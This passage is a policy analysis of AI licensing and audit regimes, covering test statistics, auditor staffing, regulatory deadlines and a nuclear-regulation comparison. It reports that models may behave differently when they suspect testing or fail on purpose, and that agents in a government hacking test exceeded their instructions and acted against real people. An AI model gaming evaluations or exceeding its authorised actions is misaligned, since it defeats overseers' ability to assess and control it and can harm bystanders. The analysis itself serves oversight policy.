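Suppose a tester runs 1,000 scenarios and sees no misbehavior. By a statistical rule of thumb, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 divided by the number of clean runs, or 0.3%. Now suppose the model raised the possibility of a test in 960 of those runs, and the tester trusts only the other 40 as a guide to ordinary use. The limit becomes 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the tester would need 30,000 clean runs in which the model didn't raise that possibility, which at the same proportion means about 750,000 runs in all.

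Discarding every run in which the model says it suspects a test is probably too strict, since those runs still contain some information. But the calculation assumes that a model always mentions such suspicions, and that the scenarios resemble real use.

Models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. This problem most affects approval rules that a model can satisfy by behaving well in an alignment test. Tests of dangerous abilities are less affected, because a model that breaks into a test server has shown that it can do so, even if it suspected a test. A model could still fail on purpose, so a failure is weaker evidence of what it can do than a success. Illinois's audits of whether a company kept its promises hardly depend on tests of the model, so a company could honestly pass an audit while nobody knew how its model would behave outside a test.

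Few dispute that the problem is real. Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its own risk report, and METR made it a main point of disagreement in a March review of an earlier report. AISI has acknowledged that it can test only a limited number of scenarios and has called for a broader set.

Lawmakers could rely less on tests before release and more on monitoring models in use. But *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that drew on 25 expert interviews, examines how monitoring and incident investigations may become harder along with audits. A rule that requires several kinds of evidence would be safer than one that relies on one kind, although all of them could weaken together.

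### People, money and time

Even good tests need people to run them, and CAISI's $10 million a year would pay for 33 technical employees at $300,000 each, including overheads, but no computing. In June, the House science committee advanced a bill to write the center into law and authorize funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The center's acting head also runs NIST (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

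The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, and its evaluation unit had 36 in July 2026. AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget and describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security research. In its first two years, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems, or about 15 a year. By the earlier estimate, an American licensing office might have to decide on 60. Its reviews could be narrower than AISI's research, but each would have to end in a decision that could survive a lawsuit.

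Testing offices can also have accidents. In August AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their instructions and acted against real people. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and could resume most of its evaluation work only around October 1. Under a licensing law, a pause like that could delay every model that needed those tests, or pressure officials to approve models without them.

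No official count of qualified AI auditors exists, because governments have barely begun to define the qualifications. California's compulsory register doesn't start until 2029. METR's work with Anthropic gives some idea of what serious auditing requires. Since October, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to Anthropic's tools and systems as the company's own risk team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. If each of the six companies in the White House accord needed a team that size, they would need 36 experienced evaluators in total, as many people as the EU's evaluation unit has.

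METR carried out its September evaluation of Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. This avoids dependence on a client's fees, but an industry of compulsory audits could hardly run on donations. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers' fees because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. The Federation accepts that adding an assessor would take extra time and money.

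Regulators and evaluators have little time because models change faster than rules. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office studied 16 federal rules and found that agencies had taken about four years on average to complete them. METR published its evaluations of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 84 days apart. At that interval, a developer would release about 17 models while an agency wrote one rule. For the second evaluation, METR had access to the model for ten business days. The FRONTIER Act would set a 180-day deadline for its main rules, which is much shorter than the average, but agencies can miss deadlines and Congress rarely punishes them for it.

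### Ordinary details or missing substance?

A critic could say these gaps make the detailed bills much less concrete than they look. A bill can name an office, an auditor, a deadline and a fine without defining what the auditor is supposed to find. If "acceptable" has no agreed meaning and no test can establish it, the developer's main duty is still undefined.

Defenders can answer that safety laws usually begin this way. American aviation rules required that catastrophic failures be "extremely improbable", and the one-in-a-billion figure came from a guidance document. The early history of nuclear regulation is a longer example that supports both sides.

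The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to run reactors under license if they gave the public "adequate protection", which it did not define. With no numerical safety standard, the Atomic Energy Commission's staff made operators design for a list of plausible accidents and usually required a strong containment building. In 1975 a government-sponsored study estimated the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over licensing, withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, after reviewers found that the study greatly understated its uncertainty. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The commission adopted numerical safety goals in 1986, when about 100 reactors were already running.

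A regulator can therefore license a dangerous technology for decades under two undefined words, though in the nuclear case it took 32 years and a serious accident to get a numerical standard. Little radiation escaped at Three Mile Island, largely because the containment building held, so the public was protected despite the regulators' poor estimates. The nearest equivalent in an AI lab is a sealed test environment, and several of those failed in 2026. Reactors also changed little for decades, which gave regulators time to learn from them.

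The staffing gap looks like an ordinary problem, since Congress could close much of it with more funding and higher pay. The acceptable level of risk is a political choice, and Congress could write a figure such as 1 in 10,000 into a bill now or tell an agency to choose one. Delay still has consequences, since Singer and colleagues expect California's early choices in carrying out SB 53 to shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

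No rule-making procedure can produce a reliable alignment test on schedule, because building one requires solving a scientific problem. If a bill sets a 2029 deadline for developers to pass such a test, the test may still not exist by then. The bill's drafters can decide in advance what happens in that case.

Companies have found that decision difficult too. Nathan Calvin of Encode criticized Anthropic because the third version of its safety policy abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A statute could take that choice away from companies. For example, it could bar developers from running their most capable new models on internet-connected computers until the regulator has certified a test for loss of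 control.
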